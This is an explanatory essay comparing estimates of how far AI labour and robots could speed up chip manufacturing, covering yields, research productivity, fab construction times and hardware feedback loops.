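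Samsung has more to gain because its 2 nm yields are reportedly near 55%. Raising them to 75% would give 36% more working chips from the same wafers. Higher yields could also bring in new customers, as Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer because TSMC's 2 nm capacity is tight (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). AI that helped Samsung find the causes of its defects could turn an underused process into a second source of AI chips years before a new fab could open.

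Memory makers could gain too. If the chance that each layer works rose from 98% to 99%, the share of 12-layer stacks that work would rise from 78% to 89%, giving 13% more usable stacks. While memory is scarce, this would increase AI chip output more than the same improvement in processor dies would.

### Research on new processes

Yield can never exceed 100%, so long-run progress depends on new processes, which have required ever more research. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

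Despite this effort, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and had risen by 2023, according to the magazine Asterisk, although chipmakers continued to fit more transistors on each chip.

AI companies could supply 18 times as many researchers by running more copies of a capable system. If research needed only thinking, and its productivity kept halving every ten years, this would sustain the old pace for about four more decades. But Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their figure also includes money spent on wafers, machines and laboratories. Some of the 18-fold rise may therefore reflect more expensive experiments, which AI labour cannot replace by itself.

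How much AI researchers could add depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A common formula in economics is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $P$ is the pace of progress, $E$ the number of experiments and $L$ the amount of thinking, all relative to today. The value of $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other. The table uses three values as illustrations. At the lowest, the formula becomes the minimum rule that applies to chip parts.

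| Can thinking replace experiments? | Pace with 18 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking and 4 times the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily ($\rho$ near 0) | 4.2 times | 32 times | 63 times |
| With difficulty ($\rho = -1$) | 1.9 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Not at all ($\rho$ very low) | 1 time | 1 time | 4 times |

In the middle row, unlimited thinking can only double the pace until researchers can run more experiments.

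The evidence from single steps rules out the bottom row, at least for simple tasks. Senior engineers in the etching game needed half as much money as juniors, and the lithography agent achieved far more than the optimiser when each had ten attempts. For a whole process, the middle row seems more likely because researchers can't yet predict how a thousand steps will interact.

A rich buyer could make experiments less scarce by building research fabs and paying for four times as many test wafers, and AI could help choose what to test on them. But each batch would still take weeks or months. A five-year research programme has time for about 18 consecutive rounds of 14 weeks. If AI halved the number of rounds and made analysis instant, the programme would take about two years. New nodes often also need new machines and materials, whose makers must go through similar cycles of building and testing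 before the fab can begin its own.

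## How much AI labour could raise chip output: the competing estimates

Building a fab, like developing a process, combines thinking with work that takes a fixed time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the most that faster thinking can save. If a share $c$ of a project's time is thinking work and AI does that work $s$ times as fast, the total time falls from $T$ to

$$T' = T\left[(1-c) + \frac{c}{s}\right]$$

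SemiAnalysis's schedule for the first phase of Terafab, for example, adds up to 43 months. The table shows how much of that time would remain with AI labour, using illustrative shares rather than measured ones.

| Share of time that is thinking | AI thinks 10 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 months | 39 months |
| 30% | 31 months | 30 months |
| 60% | 20 months | 17 months |

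The share of a project's time taken up by thinking matters far more than the speed of the AI. Thinking counts towards that share only when it holds up the project. If engineers plan the pipework while crews are still pouring foundations, planning it faster doesn't finish the project any sooner.

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer expects better planning by AI to save 3 to 6 months of a construction period of 18 to 38 months, or about a sixth. If the AI thinks ten times as fast as people, this implies that thinking takes up roughly 18% of construction time. If the share were the same for equipping and ramping up, the 43-month project would take 36 months.

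Wang applied a version of the same formula to custom chips, with a separate speed-up for each stage. He estimated that a project would go from specification to tested silicon 1.16 times as fast in the cautious case and twice as fast in the most optimistic one. Even in the most optimistic case, he assumed that making and packaging the chip would take only 9% less time.

Opening fabs sooner raises chip capacity but does not necessarily make it grow faster. If capacity grows by 14% a year and AI lets every new fab open seven months sooner, capacity will be about 8% higher at any later date but will still grow by 14% a year. Growth speeds up only if builders and toolmakers use the saved time to complete more fabs, which also requires more machines and materials.

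### The low estimate

The Samsung engineer estimates that AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. The engineer expects no larger increase over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots became available tomorrow.

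The 20% to 30% increase is in the growth rate, not the number of chips. After three years, capacity would be 8% to 11% higher than without AI. If the faster growth lasted for ten years, capacity would be 27% to 44% higher.

The engineer has spent more than three years building AI systems for fabs and is 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of what holds production back. The engineer is much less sure what advanced AI could do, and calls the 20% to 30% figure a guess. The engineer does not calculate that figure from the list of bottlenecks, and applies it equally to old and new kinds of chips, although their bottlenecks differ.

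#### The baseline

The 14% baseline, a SEMI projection for capacity on the 7 nm node and below, now looks low. Under ASML's plans, the number of installed EUV machines will grow by 20% to 23% a year from 2026 to 2028. Newer nodes need more EUV exposures per wafer, so wafer capacity will grow more slowly than the number of machines. Still, chipmakers could plausibly reach the engineer's 16.8% to 18.2% without help from advanced AI.

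The engineer's estimate also covers wafers for every customer, and total wafer output has grown much more slowly than AI chip output. 80,000 Hours calculates that the computing power of the AI chips produced each year has been growing more than 2.6-fold a year. Much of this growth came from better chips and from AI's rising share of wafers. As that share approaches its limit, AI chip output will depend more on growth in wafer capacity, and the few percentage points that the engineer expects AI to add will matter more.

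#### A slip about EUV machines

The engineer writes in some places that ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, and in others that it ships about 65 a quarter. The yearly figure is right, so the error does not weaken the argument. Shipping 65 a quarter would mean about 260 a year, enough to remove much of the bottleneck the engineer describes. The error is still a reason to check the other numbers.

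The engineer also names evidence that would change the conclusion. One example is ASML going from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years with AI's help, which is far faster than it plans to grow. Others are simulations that predict yield without test wafers, concrete that reaches full strength in hours, and a replacement for EUV that companies can quickly mass-produce.

#### What the estimate leaves out

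The engineer deliberately considers only manufacturing and excludes chip design. That is reasonable for studying fabs, but chip design is where AI labour can help soonest.

### Feedback loops in chip technology and production

The high estimates are based on a feedback loop in which AI helps make more or better chips, which then run more AI. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, distinguishes two such loops in hardware.

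| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | All labour for building and running chip factories, with robots |
| Main delays | Months to bring a new technology into fabs and make enough chips | Years to build new fabs |
| Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | About 65% | About 80% |

Forethought calls these percentages very rough. They also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

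#### When a loop accelerates

Forethought's test is whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research makes chips $2^r$ times as good, and that better chips let companies run $2^r$ times as many AI researchers. Each new doubling takes twice as much research as the last but has $2^r$ times as many researchers working on it, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long.

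| Doublings of output per doubling of research ($r$) | First step | Next step | Step after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 4 years | 3 months | 6 days |

The four years are an invented starting point. Progress slows down if $r$ is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

For chip technology, Forethought estimates from historical data that each doubling of research has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, the amount of arithmetic that a dollar buys. Figures that 80,000 Hours takes from Bloom and colleagues give a similar result. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold by 2011, or 20 doublings. That is about 4.8 doublings of transistor count for each doubling of research.

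80,000 Hours itself uses a lower estimate, based on the productivity of the whole semiconductor industry. On that measure, doubling research doubled productivity 2.5 times, a 5.6-fold improvement, rather than five times, a 32-fold improvement. Both estimates are well above one doubling of productivity per doubling of research.

But both estimates also reflect spending on experiments and equipment. Forethought accepts that counting only thinking would lower its figure, and still expects the result to be above 1, though the margin could be small. Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling the thinking alone had a quarter of the effect of doubling everything. Five doublings would then become 1.25, and the loop would accelerate, while 2.5 would become 0.63, and the loop would slow down.

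The historical record may also be too favourable, because the cost per transistor has stopped falling. The chance that AI labour alone keeps chip technology accelerating is therefore probably somewhat below Forethought's 65%.

#### The time each cycle takes

The last row of the table is impossible in practice, because nobody can design, make and install a new generation of chips in six days. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changes to the software around an AI model, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography.

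Ord describes an old thought experiment in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed would be infinite. But if no doubling can take less than a year, because fabs still have to make the chips, the first three take two years, one year and one year, and chips are eight times as fast after four years. From then on their speed doubles every year, so growth is still very fast but no longer accelerates.

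Research in other fields could strengthen the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled sectors whose discoveries make one another more productive and whose extra income pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere made growth infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this result if automation spread quickly enough. Ord's argument still matters because an economic model can let improvements build on each other continuously, while a chipmaker has to wait for each batch of wafers.

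Forethought expects improving AI to shorten the long delays, and doubts that the slowest kinds of research contribute much to progress. This view is plausible for chip technology, since existing machines can produce a better design, but less convincing for chip production, because a new fab needs every type of machine, including those that take longest to build.

### Robots that build factories

If robots did all the work of building and running fabs, twice as many robots with twice as many machines could build about twice as many fabs. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate, which is why Forethought thinks this feedback loop is more likely to produce accelerating growth than the one in chip technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which machines can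 make more machines, and also finds that automating production would have a dramatic effect.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold before reaching the limit set by the energy available on Earth. The estimate assumes that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and that solar power raises the total supply 3,000-fold. This limit is so distant that it matters little for chip output over the next decade.

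#### People directed by AI

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, divides the growth of physical production into stages. At first AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise them. Forethought estimates that workers could become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work after AI took over office jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

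Fab construction could gain from the first two, but probably not sixfold. Better organisation might halve building times in America, but Taiwanese builders are already much closer to the limit of how fast a fab can be built. Forethought's comparison with the best firms also covers all kinds of industries, and TSMC is already one of the best-run manufacturers in the world, so it probably has less room to improve than most.

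#### How fast robots could multiply

In the next stage robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double at first:

- American manufacturers produce goods worth about half of their physical capital each year. If all of this became new capital, the capital would double in two years, or in about one year with better management by AI.
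- A $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night could do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories and of building them in a hurry raises this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

Forethought's final judgement is more cautious, at a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

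Fabs look worse than the average factory by Forethought's first method. A fab that costs $25 billion to $35 billion and has revenue of $4.8 billion a year takes five to seven years to bring in as much as it cost, before subtracting materials and power. If AI made the whole process two to four times as productive, as Forethought assumes for other factories, that time would fall to between one and four years. Higher wafer prices would also shorten it, but they would not get the machines delivered sooner.

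Forethought also expects each later doubling to be faster as the robots improve, until the final stage, when very small machines might double in days or weeks. It bases that final doubling time on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce, which is weak evidence about chip factories. Forethought acknowledges that one type of machine or factory whose cost falls slowly could hold back all the others. EUV machines look like a strong candidate for such a bottleneck.

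#### Money from the chips themselves

80,000 Hours also describes a financial feedback loop, in which companies rent out their AI chips, spend the income on more chips, and use those to run better AI that earns more per chip. Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so revenue per unit of computing power has not fallen as supply has grown.

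This is good evidence that customers will keep paying for more chips, but weaker evidence that factories can make them, since unlimited money would probably raise output by only 20% to 40% within two years. 80,000 Hours accepts that production becomes harder to expand as it grows and that thinking loses value when it is abundant, so it expects robots to become the most profitable investment.

80,000 Hours thinks that hardware and robots could transform the economy over 5 to 20 years. It says factories that now make 90 million cars a year might instead make 100 million to a billion robots. It also cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots that cost under $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year. These forecasts cover the whole economy, and chip production could grow faster or more slowly.

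### Why the estimates differ

#### The time horizon

The engineer's figure covers two to three years, while Forethought's analysis is mainly about where the feedback loops eventually lead. The engineer and Forethought both expect new fabs to take years. In the slowest of Forethought's three scenarios, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

The low estimate is therefore more useful for the first three years, at least for the number of wafers. A fab ordered after powerful AI arrives would add little output in that time, even if AI shortened the project by several months. The low estimate is much less reliable after ten years, because chipmakers would have had time to build several generations of factories and machines.

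#### What robots would do

The engineer expects robots to raise a fab's output by less than 1%, mainly by reducing waste. Automated systems already carry wafers and run the tools, so people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A single wrong repair can be so costly that fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. This argument is convincing for a fab that is already running.

Robots could do much more on building sites. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build. That is about a year's work for 4,400 robots, if each works at human speed for 8,000 hours. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $440 million, less than 2% of the price of the fab. They could relieve the shortage of electricians and pipefitters, but would still have to wait for earlier stages to finish.

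The greatest gain would come from robots that could build the chipmaking machines. The engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine months including installation in the fab. Robots could assemble many machines at once, so output could grow even if each still took as long. But they would need all the parts, including Zeiss's mirrors, and a general-purpose robot that can lay pipes may still be years away from being able to finish a mirror.

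#### Labour's share of the cost

Labour accounts for perhaps 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern fab, which might suggest that it cannot be an important bottleneck. A standard formula in economics shows why this does not follow:

$$Y = L^{0.25}K^{0.75}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour and $K$ is capital such as buildings and machines. If workers and owners of capital are paid according to what they add to output, labour receives 25% of the income whether workers are plentiful or scarce. One therefore cannot tell from this share which input is holding back growth.

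If the amount of labour is fixed, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and output stops growing. The level at which it stops is proportional to the amount of labour. The next table shows the formula's results when labour suddenly increases tenfold, assuming 10% of capital wears out each year and companies invest a constant share of output.

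| Time after labour increases tenfold | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.8 times |
| 5 years | 2.3 times |
| 10 years | 2.9 times |
| 20 years | 4.0 times |
| In the very long run | 10 times |

The low cost share is therefore a poor guide to the long run, but a better one to the next few years. Output grows tenfold only after companies have built ten times as much capital, which takes decades unless they invest a larger share of output. The tenfold increase in labour also has to include physical labour, so office AI without robots would raise output less.

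The early figures are probably too high for chipmaking because the formula assumes that labour can easily replace machines. A fab with ten times as many staff could not print 1.8 times as many wafers on the same EUV machines.

#### Replacing experiments with thinking

In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Amdahl's law includes the first two factors and assumes that the remaining tasks take as long as before. That assumption is too pessimistic if AI can make some of those tasks unnecessary, for example by choosing better experiments.

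Extra copies of an AI researcher speed up progress only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one. Chip design is fairly easy to divide because agents can work on separate circuits, but finding the cause of a defect is harder to divide once thousands of agents are waiting for the same test wafer.

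#### More wafers or better chips

The engineer measures wafer capacity, while Forethought's figure for chip technology measures arithmetic per dollar. Neither is quite the same as the total computing power that factories can supply. Cheaper chips improve arithmetic per dollar even if factories make no more of them.

The next table combines capacity with chip efficiency. Its capacity figures are the 14% baseline and the middle of the engineer's range. Chips improve by either 35% a year, which is Dean's forecast, or 50%, an invented figure for faster improvement with AI labour. The table assumes that AI's share of wafers stays constant.

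| Growth in capacity | Improvement in chips | Yearly production of computing power after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 35% | 3.6 times today's |
| 17.5% | 35% | 4.0 times |
| 14% | 50% | 5.0 times |
| 17.5% | 50% | 5.5 times |

The engineer's faster growth in capacity adds about 10% to production in the third year. Better chips add 37%, and the two together add 50%. AI labour could therefore raise computing power substantially within three years with only a small increase in wafers. The gain from better chips would be smaller if designers could not get enough memory for them.
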